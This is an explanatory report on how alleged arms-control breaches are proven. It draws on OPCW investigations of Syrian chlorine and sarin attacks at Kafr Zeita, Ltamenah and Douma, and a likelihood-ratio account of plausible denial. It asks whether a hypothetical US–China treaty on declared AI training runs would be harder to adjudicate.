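# Whether alleged violations of AI agreements would be harder to adjudicate than chemical weapons use

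## What it takes to prove that a state broke an arms agreement

In arms control agreements, states promise to give up certain weapons, or to limit how many they hold and what they do with them. Some agreements include verification, in which inspectors or instruments check whether the parties keep the promise. When one state accuses another of cheating, somebody has to find out what happened and decide whether it broke the treaty. Chemical weapons have led to many such disputes, and investigators of an alleged gas attack can test soil, blood and pieces of munitions. Governments and researchers are now discussing agreements on artificial intelligence, where the evidence might be computer chips, electricity use, logs and the outputs of AI models, all of which lawful work also involves. It is an open question whether a state could more easily deny breaking an AI agreement, and whether the dispute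 would be harder to settle. No AI treaty with verification was in force in December 2026, so any claim about AI breaches rests on proposals and on the most similar real disputes.

### Four steps between suspicion and verdict

Proving that a state broke an arms agreement takes four steps. First, somebody detects an event, such as a rush of choking patients into a hospital or an unexplained building on a satellite image. Second, investigators establish what happened, for example whether the patients breathed chlorine and whether it came from a weapon or a burst industrial tank. The third step is attribution, which means finding out who did it. The fourth is adjudication, in which an authorised body decides whether the established facts amount to a breach. A case can stall at any step. Investigators may be certain that chlorine killed people but not know whose aircraft dropped it. Even if they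 do know, the states with the power to judge may refuse to do so.

Proving a breach depends on traces, meaning anything an act leaves behind that an investigator can examine, from a chemical residue to a power record. The traces available depend largely on the kind of breach. A use breach consists of using something banned, as in a gas attack. It happens at a particular place and time and usually leaves victims, so it is rarely hard to detect, but it is often hard to attribute, especially in a war with several armed parties. A development breach consists of making or holding something banned, as in a secret weapons programme. It is usually easy to attribute if inspectors find a hidden factory on a state's territory, but they have to find the factory and then show what it was for. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies of security treaties,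 describes how the Soviet Union developed biological weapons in secret until defectors exposed the programme.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements it. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, employs the inspectors and investigators. All member states sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which elects an Executive Council of 41 states.

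*Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a procedure for accusations. A state that doubts another's compliance can ask it for an explanation, directly or through the Executive Council, and the other state has ten days to answer. If the answer does not satisfy the accuser, the Council may have the Director-General set up a group of experts to review the available data.

The stronger instrument is the challenge inspection, which any member can demand at any facility or location under another member's control. The accused state has no right to refuse and may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote, within 12 hours of receiving the request, that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. The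 inspected state may shield sensitive installations and unrelated confidential data, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it complies. The Council then reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether any non-compliance occurred and whether the accuser abused the right to request an inspection. Investigations of alleged use follow separate rules in the treaty's annex.

No member state had requested a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use since 1997, the Director-General reported in the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and news outlets had reported no request by late November 2026. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of treaty inspections by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari at Uppsala University, says that challenge inspections go unused when a great power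 backs the violator. Member states have instead asked the Secretariat for improvised operations, especially in Syria but also in Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom.

For Syria, the OPCW split the work between two teams. The Fact-Finding Mission, set up in 2014, determines whether anyone used toxic chemicals as weapons. Its mandate, as the OPCW describes it, does not include identifying who used them. The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which began work in 2019, does that for incidents in which the Fact-Finding Mission has found use or likely use. A new Office of Special Missions has handled both jobs since June 2025, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026).

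In the IIT's fifth report, on a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita in 2016, the OPCW (2026) states that the team is not a judicial body and has no authority to make final findings of non-compliance. The IIT makes factual findings about who did what. The Council and Conference make legal findings about whether a state's conduct was wrongful and what follows from that, and courts do the same for individuals. The IIT also cannot compel anyone to hand over information.

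The IIT's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", which international fact-finding bodies commonly use. The IIT explains it as a sufficient and reliable body of information. This standard is lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it is not expressed as a percentage.

One Syrian case went through all four steps in four years. In March 2017 aircraft attacked the town of Ltamenah twice with sarin, a nerve agent, and once with chlorine. The IIT reported in April 2020 that it had reasonable grounds to hold the Syrian air force responsible. In July 2020 the Council gave Damascus 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions behind the attacks, disclose any chemical weapons it still had, and correct the declaration it had made on joining the treaty in 2013. Proof of use also became proof of a development breach, because the Council inferred from the attacks that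 Syria could not have declared and destroyed its whole programme. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, an opinion article by Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the advocacy group Syrian Network for Human Rights, points out this inference.

Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference adopted the decision published in the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021). The decision suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office in the organisation. The OPCW had never suspended a member's rights before, as Quinn and Masterson (2021) noted in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. DW reported 87 votes in favor, 15 against and 34 abstentions, with a two-thirds majority required. Abstentions evidently did not count towards the total, since 87 of 136 would have fallen just short. Adjudication under this treaty depends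 on a vote among governments, even when the evidence convinces chemists.

The Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reported. By then the Assad government had fallen and its successors had opened sites and records to the OPCW. Nineteen of the 26 issues that the Secretariat had raised were still unresolved, according to Abdulghany, so this too was a political judgement. The clearest confirmation of the development breach came from Syria, whose new authorities amended the 2013 declaration in June 2026 to add facilities, materials and munitions that the old government had left out. The Secretariat had said for years that the declaration was incomplete, but Syria agreed only after the change of government.

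### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. According to Wasil and colleagues, it has no formal process for inspection or verification and relies on its members' commitments and the information they choose to share. A state that suspects another of a violation can consult it directly or at a meeting of the parties. If that fails, it can lodge a complaint with the United Nations Security Council, which may open an investigation, though any of the Council's five permanent members can veto it.

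The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons at the request of a member state. The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention based their own challenge inspections and use investigations on this mechanism. But the Secretary-General's mechanism covers only use. If a state believes its neighbour is making anthrax in a vaccine plant but has not yet released any, it cannot get an investigation without the Security Council's agreement. It can publish its own intelligence and hope that others believe it. A state that suspected its neighbour of making chemical weapons could demand an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though no state has ever done so.

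### How much a trace proves

How strongly a trace supports an accusation depends on two probabilities: the chance of finding it if the accused is guilty, and the chance of finding it if the accused is innocent. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. To use it, take the odds of guilt before the trace turned up and multiply:

odds of guilt afterwards = odds of guilt before × likelihood ratio

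Suppose an analyst puts the odds of guilt at 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%), based only on the accused state's motives and record. Inspectors then find a trace that would turn up in 50% of guilty cases and 1% of innocent ones. The likelihood ratio is 50, so the odds become 1/4 × 50, or 12.5 to 1, and the probability of guilt is 12.5/13.5, about 93%.

Now the accused state replies that a lawful activity leaves the same trace. The analyst investigates and concludes that the trace would turn up in 10% of innocent cases, ten times as often as first thought. The trace is as likely as before if the state is guilty, but the ratio drops from 50 to 5. The odds of guilt come to 1.25 to 1, and the probability falls to about 56%. A plausible denial, meaning one with an innocent explanation that fits the known evidence, works in this way. On these numbers the accused is still more likely guilty than not,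 but few governments would want to impose sanctions when the odds are so close to even.

A lawful explanation weakens the evidence this much only if enough innocent states would be engaged in the lawful activity. Suppose the activity always leaves the trace and 9 in 100 innocent states would be engaged in it. Then the chance of finding the trace on an innocent state is 0.09 × 1 + 0.91 × 0.01, or roughly the 10% in the example. If only one in a thousand innocent states would be engaged in it, that chance stays close to 1% and the probability of guilt stays at about 92%.

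Proof therefore depends on how common the innocent activity is, so it matters whether a technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both permitted and prohibited uses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with AI, where the same cluster of chips can train medical models or cyberweapons. A government whose bomb fragments carry sarin cannot claim a civilian purpose such as making fertiliser. It may have to resort to a staging claim, the defence that somebody planted or faked the evidence.

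A second, independent trace with a ratio of 5 would lift the 56% back to 86%. A second trace adds much less if the same lawful activity would leave both, so investigators should look for evidence which that activity cannot explain.

Two governments can also read the same report in good faith and disagree because they started with different odds. An observer who began at odds of 1 to 99, perhaps because the accused is a trusted ally, would put the probability of a violation at only about 34% after seeing the original fifty-fold trace.

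Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that somebody spreads on purpose to stop others from accepting a finding, whatever the evidence. It need not change the likelihood ratio. A government can attack the investigators' motives without answering the chemical evidence, or put out several contradictory stories. The evidence still supports 93%, but the campaign succeeds if enough delegations vote no.

### AI agreements in December 2026

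No AI treaty provides for inspectors, and the understandings on AI that the United States and China have reached so far contain almost none of what is needed to prove a violation. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that rise to the level of national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent presented this as a channel for communication and nothing like a treaty. After a summit later that month, the US announced a bilateral AI dialogue and an incident channel, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions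 made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. A state accused of breaking such a pledge could dispute what it had promised before anyone examined the evidence.

Examining AI breaches in detail therefore requires imagining a treaty first. *Proving the Negative* (2026), by Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, offers a usable one. Under this treaty, the United States and China would have to declare large training runs in advance. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, usually on thousands of specialised chips. The treaty would set a compute threshold, measured in arithmetic operations, and would prohibit any run above it on the chips it covers unless the state had declared the run and monitors were watching it. It would give each side warning of the other's large runs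 but would not cap how capable the models could become.

National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat under joint US and Chinese control would receive some of these records, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request managed access to a site when something looked wrong. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences are. Daley calls the case deliberately demanding and does not offer it as a blueprint, since a real regime would also need to include the other countries that host chips and cloud services. The case assumes that both governments want warning badly enough to accept some monitoring, although monitoring can also reveal secrets.

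An undeclared training run above the threshold would be a development breach whatever its purpose, so a state could not excuse it by showing that the model was for medicine rather than weapons. The state could still claim that the run stayed below the threshold, or that its chips were doing lawful work other than training, such as answering requests from a finished model's users. Attribution could be simple if the run took place in one data centre, but much harder if a state spread it across several firms or countries.

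Daley's article leaves open who would judge a disputed case. The nearest precedent is New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. A commission of the two countries handled compliance disputes, and Wasil and colleagues note that it decided by consensus. In January 2023 the US State Department reported that Russia was not complying with the treaty because it had refused to reschedule inspections or to meet in the commission. Russia suspended its participation the next month. A US–China commission that also decided by consensus would let the accused state block any finding against it.

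## Forensic evidence of chemical attacks in Syria

Before governments can vote on an accusation, investigators have to gather the evidence, often while the accused state refuses to help. The IIT's fifth report, published by the OPCW in January 2026, shows how much they can still prove from physical traces. It concerns a chlorine attack on 1 October 2016 at Kafr Zeita, a town in Hama province that armed opposition groups held at the time.

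Between 19:00 and 19:40 that evening, people in a valley outside the town heard a helicopter and then an impact without the loud explosion of an ordinary barrel bomb. A yellow gas cylinder had struck the ground above a cave system that opposition fighters were using and tumbled down the slope. Witnesses described a dark yellow cloud and a smell like chlorine-based cleaning products. The gas injured 35 named people and affected dozens more, but nobody died. The Syrian government at the time denied using chemical weapons against Syrians and argued that a gas attack in an open valley would have been militarily pointless.

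The IIT worked on the case from March 2024 to December 2025. It reviewed over 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples, and it engaged nine independent experts, one of whom simulated more than 40,000 trajectories of a falling cylinder. It never reached the site in Kafr Zeita, because the old government refused it entry and, after that government fell in December 2024, security and logistical problems prevented a visit. The main physical evidence was the cylinder, which the OPCW had held since April 2017. The IIT took 12 of the 13 samples from the cylinder in October 2024, eight years after the attack.

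### The chemistry of the cylinder

Industry stores chlorine as a liquefied gas in steel cylinders. Dry chlorine barely corrodes steel, but when it escapes into moist air it forms hypochlorous and hydrochloric acid, which corrode metal quickly. Photographs from the morning after the attack show rust near the top of the cylinder, where the paint had come off. The IIT's chemists had to establish that chlorine had caused this rust and had come from this cylinder.

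Two laboratories measured 2.9 milligrams of chloride per gram of rust from inside the cylinder, which fits a vessel that had stored chlorine. Two rust samples from the outside of the neck contained 1.4 and 1.9 milligrams per gram, about seven times as much as two from the outside of the body, which contained 0.2 and 0.3. Rust in inland rural areas normally contains almost no chloride. A jet of chlorine from the top of the cylinder would produce this pattern, because the gas thins out as it spreads. But chloride is common, and it could also have come from hydrochloric acid or sea salt.

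The paint held a more specific trace. It was alkyd paint, which contains fatty acids with a double bond between two carbon atoms. Chlorine reacts at that bond and attaches a chlorine atom to each carbon. The IIT commissioned research to find a product of this reaction that laboratories could detect in old paint, and settled on a chlorinated fatty acid, 9,10-dichlorooctadecanoic acid. Its level was 21 times higher at the base of the cylinder's neck than on the body. But the IIT acknowledges in a footnote that household bleach can produce the same compound, so a sceptic could still suppose that somebody had poured bleach over the top of an old cylinder.

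The valve made that explanation very hard to defend. Its upper part had broken off, leaving a stump of yellow brass, an alloy of copper and zinc, in the neck. Chlorine gas draws zinc out of a brass surface, leaving the copper behind and turning the metal from yellow to red-brown. The bulk of the stump was 62% copper, but beneath a white layer of corrosion, its surface was 95.9% copper on the inner side and 94.2% on the outer. A reference piece of brass that a laboratory had exposed to chlorine gas reached 90%.

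The laboratory then tried to reproduce the colour with other chemicals. After 30 minutes in concentrated chlorine gas, yellow brass turned a similar red-brown. Bleach turned it black-green. Hydrochloric acid gave it only a limited brown tint, even after 24 hours.

These traces are stronger evidence together than any one would be alone. Hydrochloric acid could explain the chloride in the rust, but it would not chlorinate the paint in this way or turn the brass the observed colour. Bleach could explain the paint but not the brass. The IIT concluded that chlorine gas was the only plausible cause of the discoloration. The experiments excluded only the two other chemicals that the laboratory tried, but anyone disputing the conclusion now has to name a third and show that it fits the whole pattern.

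### Whether somebody staged the attack

The IIT used the chemical evidence to test two versions of the claim that the attack was staged. In one, someone had brought an empty commercial cylinder to the valley and made it look like a weapon. They would have had to deform and rupture the steel without explosives, since the Fact-Finding Mission had found no explosive residue on it. They would also have had to imitate the chemical traces, including how these faded from the cylinder's neck towards its body. The IIT judged that this would have taken a trained team of highly skilled chemists using several chemicals. It found no sign of such an operation and called the hypothesis highly unlikely.

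The other version was harder to refute by chemistry alone, because a cylinder moved from an earlier chlorine attack would already have carried the right chloride, paint marker and copper layer. Photographs settled the matter. They showed that the brass stump was still a vivid red-brown about 15 hours after the attack, but that a thick layer of corrosion had covered it by April 2017. To see how fast this happens, the IIT compared two photographs of a cylinder from a later attack, at Saraqib in February 2018. The brass had visibly changed between the first photograph, taken less than 12 hours after that attack, and the second, taken 14 days after it.

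The Kafr Zeita cylinder must therefore have released its gas recently. The IIT knew of no other reported chlorine cylinder attack in the area at the right time, so it ruled out the possibility that someone had staged the scene with a used cylinder. This conclusion depends on dating the release by comparison with one other cylinder, and on assuming that no nearby attack had gone unreported. The cylinder's metal frame gives it some support, because the IIT knew of no earlier attack with a munition of that design, and someone staging the scene would have had no obvious place to find a used one.

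The chemical results leave open the further possibility that somebody carried a full cylinder into the valley and broke it open there, which would also have released real chlorine and freshly discoloured the brass. To exclude this, the IIT had to show how the cylinder reached the ground.

### From the cylinder to a helicopter

A ballistics expert simulated impacts on rocky soil to find what would produce the bulge in the cylinder's nose. The best match was an impact at 120 metres per second (about 430 kilometres per hour), within 20 degrees of perpendicular to the ground. The valley's ridge stands only 20 to 30 metres above its floor. Ignoring air resistance, an object that falls from a height *h* lands at a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared). For 30 metres this is about 24 metres per second, a fifth of the simulated speed, so pushing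 the cylinder off the ridge could not have caused the bulge.

The expert also judged that recreating the bulge with explosives, pressurised gas or liquids would have been extremely complex. Because the cylinder showed no sign of a rocket motor and, with its frame and fins, was far too large for any known artillery piece in the conflict, a munitions specialist ruled out a ground launch, which left a drop from the air.

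A second expert calculated which drops would cause such an impact. A helicopter could have released the cylinder from above 800 metres if it was flying slowly, at 10 metres per second, or from above 550 metres if it was flying near its top speed of 70 metres per second. A fixed-wing aircraft flying at 110 metres per second could also have dropped it from no more than 150 metres, but only if it crossed the valley from north-west to south-east. That did not fit the flight paths that witnesses described, and 20 witnesses to the attack said they had seen or heard a helicopter. The IIT therefore relied on testimony as well as physics to identify even the type of aircraft.

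The IIT also had to infer which base the helicopter came from. It considered 13 airbases within range of an Mi-8/17, the Soviet-designed transport helicopter that best fitted the evidence. It ruled out six because they were held by opposition groups, which flew no manned aircraft. It also ruled out Aleppo's airport, which was too close to the front line to launch chemical missions against targets more than 100 kilometres away. Satellite images showed Mi-8/17s at four of the remaining six bases. Witnesses pointed to one of those four, Hama. They included at least five spotters, who tracked military aircraft and warned people in opposition areas of air strikes.

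One piece of evidence counts somewhat against the finding. In September 2025 Syria's new authorities gave the IIT flight records for Hama airbase on the day of the attack, and these show no Mi-8/17 take-off at a matching time. Experts told the IIT that leaving a chemical mission out of the records would have been consistent with Syrian secrecy about such missions. That is plausible, but the missing entry is still more likely if no such flight took place than if one did. How strongly it counts against the finding depends on how regularly the air force left these missions out of its records. The IIT also received recordings said to be of the pilot talking to flight control at Hama, but it could not authenticate them.

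The helicopter could in principle have been Russian. Russia flew Mi-8/17s in Syria in 2016, and the Russian and Syrian air forces together controlled the airspace over Kafr Zeita. No test on the cylinder could show whether the crew was Syrian or Russian. The IIT attributed the attack to Syria for two reasons. It had traced the flight to Hama, where, according to documents and at least one witness, several of the helicopters were under the command of the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian unit. It also had no information that anyone else had operated the aircraft. The IIT learned that the high command had delegated authority over chlorine use to operational commanders, but it could not establish who ordered this attack.

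### How sarin points to its maker

Chemists can make sarin by several routes and from different raw materials, and the impurities left in the product can show which ones they used. Investigators who know how a suspect makes sarin can therefore check whether the impurities found in a crater match that method. The IIT did this in its first report (OPCW, 2020), on the March 2017 attacks at Ltamenah.

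Syria had designed an aerial bomb, the M4000, to carry sarin in binary form, so crews produced the nerve agent only shortly before use. The front compartment held methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF), and the rear one held isopropanol and hexamine. Before loading the bomb onto an aircraft, the crew used a paddle inside it to pierce the membrane between the compartments and mix the contents. DF and isopropanol react to form sarin and an acid, which the hexamine takes up. Impurities from the production of DF carry over into the finished sarin.

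The OPCW had samples of DF from Syria's stockpile, and three laboratories analysed five of them by several techniques. One laboratory then made sarin from two of the five, which differed in composition, and from its own batch of DF. The chemicals that appeared in these experiments correlated strongly with those that laboratories had found in samples from Ltamenah. They also correlated with those in samples from Khan Shaykhun, which suffered a sarin attack five days after the last Ltamenah strike.

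Such a match identifies the maker only if nobody else makes sarin in the same way. The IIT had no information that any other state or group did, but the strength of this argument depends on how much investigators know about other programmes, some of which may be secret. Outside chemists also cannot check the comparison in full, because the OPCW classified the annex with the detailed analysis. Every member state may read it, but the public version does not name the impurities that matched.

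Even a perfect match would show only who made the sarin, not who released it. Opposition fighters might have stolen it, or contaminated old bomb parts and planted them. Theft was hard to argue because Syria had repeatedly told the OPCW that its chemical stockpile was under its full control at all times, and that by November 2013 it had destroyed all its M4000 bombs or used them as conventional weapons. The IIT searched for evidence that Syria had lost control of any of these bombs and found none.

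The remains of the bomb used in the attack of 30 March included two intact plugs for its filling holes, which specialists could open only with considerable difficulty. Laboratories found chemicals typical of Syrian binary sarin inside the plugs. Part of the mixing paddle still contained the kind of grease that would lubricate its axis, and the fuze showed signs of having worked normally on impact. The IIT therefore considered it extremely unlikely that somebody had added the chemicals to all these parts afterwards.

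### Chlorine leaves a weaker trail

The Ltamenah report also covers a chlorine attack in the same week, which allows a direct comparison. On 25 March 2017 a cylinder broke through the roof of a hospital in a cave and released its contents. Soil and mud near the cylinders contained more chloride than samples from 50 and 150 metres away, and most samples contained chlorinated organic compounds that seldom occur naturally. But according to the OPCW, no single chemical would unequivocally show both that chlorine gas was used and where it came from. A medical expert who reviewed the patients' records could not conclude with high confidence from the symptoms alone that chlorine had caused them.

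The IIT relied largely on other evidence to attribute this attack. Spotters had warned that two helicopters had left Hama airbase 15 to 20 minutes before the cylinder fell. Witnesses described the aircraft's path, and one of them drew it for the investigators. Intercepted communications gave an altitude of just under 4,000 metres. The cylinder had marks from a steel frame like those on other Syrian chlorine bombs, and its diameter of about 38 centimetres was consistent with the roughly 60-centimetre hole in the roof.

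By 2026 the tests on brass had made it much easier to prove that a cylinder had released chlorine gas, but they did not help to trace the gas to a producer. Water utilities and makers of plastics, paper and medicines all use chlorine, and neither report identifies any chemical feature that would distinguish a military supply from a civilian one.

The container is dual-use as well. Stamps on the Kafr Zeita cylinder listed a Chinese manufacturer, 2001 as the year of production and chlorine as the contents. The January report treated these stamps as one indication of what the cylinder had held. In March 2026 the OPCW added a correction noting that industrial gas cylinders have multiple uses and that the table of markings was not meant to indicate this cylinder's origin or contents. The chloride on the inner wall is still evidence of the contents.

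Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, chlorine counts as a chemical weapon when somebody holds or uses it for a prohibited purpose. At Kafr Zeita, much of the evidence of purpose came from how the cylinder had been modified. Somebody had strapped it into a steel frame with stabilising fins and, in the IIT's assessment, added a disc to make it fall nose first. The cap that normally protects the valve was missing, which made the cylinder more likely to burst open. A water utility would have no reason to do any of this. AI chips, like chlorine, have both permitted and prohibited uses, so an inspector who found a cluster of them would also need evidence of purpose. But a banned training run need not involve such visible changes to the hardware.

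Most of the attacks attributed to the Syrian government involved chlorine, which provides weaker chemical evidence than sarin. The IIT has attributed six attacks to the Syrian air force, and four of them involved chlorine, including the one at Douma in 2018. Before the IIT existed, a joint mechanism of the OPCW and the United Nations had attributed four attacks to the Syrian government. Three of those also involved chlorine, according to a table in *Chemical and biological security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Matching sarin to its maker could therefore help attribute only three of the ten attacks.

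### A finding after nine years

The IIT had to wait for the Fact-Finding Mission's report on Kafr Zeita, which came in January 2022, more than five years after the attack. The IIT began work two years later. By then some witnesses struggled to recall details or find documents from the time. The hospital that had treated the first casualties had been in ruins since 2021, and technical experts advised that a visit to the site would probably add little.

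The delay did give the IIT one argument that nobody could have made in 2016. The Kafr Zeita attack was the first known use of a chlorine cylinder in a three-finned frame, a design that Syrian forces later made standard. Someone trying to make the government look guilty would probably have copied a bomb it was already known to use, and could hardly have guessed its next design. The IIT published its finding 13 months after the government it held responsible lost power.

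## How chemical weapons findings were denied

By the time the IIT published its finding on Kafr Zeita, nobody in Damascus had a reason to dispute it. The attack at Douma on 7 April 2018 was a harder test of whether strong physical evidence can settle a dispute. Syria and Russia denied the attack from the start, and two of the OPCW's own inspectors later rejected the organisation's account of it.

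Douma, about 10 kilometres north-east of Damascus, was the last town in eastern Ghouta that the armed opposition still held in April 2018. The IIT's third report (OPCW, 2023) concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter dropped two yellow cylinders of chlorine on apartment buildings there between 19:10 and 19:40. One cylinder lodged in a hole in a rooftop balcony and emptied quickly into the building below, where people were sheltering from the bombardment. The gas killed 43 of them. The other cylinder broke through the roof of an empty building, came to rest on a bed and leaked slowly. The armed group that controlled Douma negotiated its surrender the next morning.

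### From no attack to a staged attack

Russian officers visited the building with the rooftop cylinder on 9 April, and the Russian military's reconciliation centre in Syria announced that it had found no victims and no sign of chemical weapons. On 14 April, before OPCW inspectors had seen either building, the United States, the United Kingdom and France bombed Syrian government sites in response to the attack. The inspectors reached the rooftop on 21 April and the bedroom on 25 April, with Russian military police guarding both. Because the air strikes came before the inspections, defenders of the Syrian government could later claim that the OPCW had manipulated evidence to justify the strikes. *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019), an article on al-bab, a website about the Arab world, examined that charge.

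The Fact-Finding Mission published its interim report in July 2018. By then, laboratories had tested 29 of 129 samples and found possible evidence of chlorine but none of sarin or a similar nerve agent, according to al-bab's *OPCW finds possible use of chlorine, no evidence of sarin, in Douma* (2018). In its final report, in March 2019, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. It called chlorine gas the likely chemical and the cylinders a possible source. This cautious wording left many other explanations possible.

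Syria and Russia said that armed groups and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation, had staged the attack with Western support. In different versions of this claim, those accused had faked hospital videos, brought in the bodies of people killed elsewhere, carried the cylinders into the buildings, or spread bleach or pesticide to imitate chlorine.

The chemical evidence ruled out some of these. Concrete, fabric and paint can contain phenols, molecules that take up chlorine atoms one at a time, each harder to attach than the last. Bleach can attach three, but the IIT's chemist found no scientific record of it attaching a fourth, which requires chlorine gas at high concentration. Laboratories found phenols with four chlorine atoms in concrete under the rooftop cylinder, and in a pillow cover and wall paint near the other cylinder. The same compound also contaminates an old pesticide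 used to preserve wood, but the samples contained none of that pesticide's main ingredient.

Conifer wood from both buildings held a second trace, a pair of compounds that no single chemical except chlorine gas would produce together. Scientists did not yet know of this trace in April 2018, and faking it would have required treating the wood with bleach and hydrochloric acid separately, rinsing in between.

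Russia's position shifted as this evidence came out. In a May 2019 letter to the United Nations, it no longer contested that the cylinders may have contained chlorine, and in 2021 Syria itself called them "chlorine cylinders". Chemical evidence had settled what was in the cylinders, and the dispute moved to how they got there, with both governments still denying that a helicopter had dropped them.

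### How the cylinders got there

In May 2019, someone leaked an engineering assessment of the two cylinders from Douma to the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of academics who disputed Western accounts of the war. Its author, whom the OPCW calls Inspector A, was a former OPCW team leader who had taken measurements at one of the Douma sites and helped to process the cylinders. He judged that both cylinders were more probably placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft.

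Inspector A used a simulation to argue that somebody had laid the cylinder in an existing crater on the rooftop. He assumed a fall of at least 500 metres and calculated that the cylinder would then have gone right through the concrete, but the real one had stopped in the hole. The IIT's experts replied that he had given no reason for the 500 metres. Ignoring air resistance, an object falling that far lands at about 99 metres per second. The experts' own simulations reproduced the crater at 55 metres per second, which corresponds to a fall of about 175 metres. On their reading, Inspector A had shown only that the cylinder did not fall from high up.

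He had some grounds for expecting a high drop. Russia maintained that Syrian helicopters never flew below 2,000 metres over towns, because fighters on the ground could hit them, and the IIT had accepted an altitude of almost 4,000 metres for the chlorine attack at Ltamenah. The IIT answered that the Ltamenah helicopter had flown in daylight, whereas the Douma attack came after sunset, and that the aircraft could easily operate below 1,000 metres. Flight observation data showed at least five Mi-8/17 helicopters circling over Douma during the half-hour in question. Neither Syria nor Russia supplied its own flight records, which could have settled the point.

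There were two more objections about the bedroom cylinder. First, Inspector A could not see how it had passed through the hole in the roof with its valve intact. The hole was 166 centimetres long, and the IIT's experts put the cylinder and its steel frame at 167.5 centimetres before impact. The experts answered this well by estimating that the impact, which bent the fins and tore the tail of the frame, had shortened the whole assembly to about 150 centimetres. The second objection was that the bed was not under the hole, and that the cylinder on it pointed the opposite way from its direction of flight. The experts described how the cylinder could have turned as it came through the roof, bounced off the floor and turned again.

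This shows that the scene could have come about without anyone arranging it, but it is not evidence that it did. The IIT remarked that the bed was as unlikely a resting place as any other spot in the room. That is true of a cylinder that bounced, but a person staging the scene could have chosen the bed, so the cylinder's position counts slightly in favour of staging.

The damage is much stronger evidence against staging. In tests, replicas dropped from 16 metres, the height difference between the bedroom roof and the tallest building beside it, did not break through a concrete roof. The paint on the rooftop cylinder had the grid pattern of a metal mesh that it had struck at speed. Each full assembly weighed almost 300 kilograms, and somebody would have had to carry it up several flights of stairs, under shelling, without being seen by a witness or recorded by a camera. An empty one would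 have been lighter, but it could not have released the gas.

Some of this evidence cannot be rechecked. Photographs show that somebody rotated the rooftop cylinder and removed most of its frame before the inspectors arrived, although the IIT considered this immaterial. Syria kept both cylinders in storage, and in July 2021 it told the OPCW that an air strike had destroyed them the month before. The OPCW has not published the three expert studies of the impacts that the Fact-Finding Mission commissioned.

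### What killed the people in the building

The other main objection concerned the victims' symptoms. In June 2018 members of the Fact-Finding Mission consulted toxicologists, and WikiLeaks published minutes of the meeting in December 2019. According to the minutes, the toxicologists saw no correlation between the symptoms and exposure to chlorine. Videos showed foam around the mouths of the dead. Such foam comes from fluid in the lungs, and the toxicologists thought the foam could not have formed in the three to four hours between the reported attack and the filming. Critics complained that the OPCW had left this opinion out of its published reports.

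This is the most serious objection because it came from specialists whom the mission itself had chosen. The IIT put the question to a toxicologist who had never worked on the case and provided anonymised accounts from 55 people. The answer depended on the dose. At 25 to 50 parts per million, fluid does take three to four hours to collect in the lungs. Above 50 parts per million, breathing symptoms begin abruptly, and above 400 parts per million, people die within minutes. The IIT had information that the concentration in the building reached at least 1,000 parts per million.

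Two independent models of how the gas spread supported this. They showed lethal concentrations on the second floor within 60 seconds and on every floor within three minutes. They also help explain why so many people died on the stairs. Residents had learned to climb during a chemical attack because chlorine sinks, but this time the gas was coming from the roof.

The medical evidence remains the weakest part of the case. The IIT acknowledged that none of the symptoms is exclusive to chlorine. It attributed contorted limbs and incontinence to seizures caused by lack of oxygen, but offered no separate explanation for the victims' constricted pupils, which doctors associate more with nerve agents. No laboratory found a nerve agent. A reader who agrees with the toxicologists of 2018 could reasonably disregard the symptoms, but would still need another explanation for the evidence from the concrete,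 the wood and the craters.

### The inquiry into the inspectors

The OPCW first responded to the leak by investigating the people behind it. Its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), for which external investigators interviewed 29 people, described how the two dissenters had worked. Inspector A supported the Fact-Finding Mission but was never a member of it. After the team leader told him not to contact outsiders, he enlisted university professors to help with his assessment and gave them a USB drive containing confidential files. Inspector B belonged to the mission but never left its command post in Damascus, because he had not completed the training for field work. He raised concerns about the draft interim report, then agreed to the final version in writing and left the organisation in August 2018. The mission did most of its analysis over the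 next seven months, when neither man had access to it.

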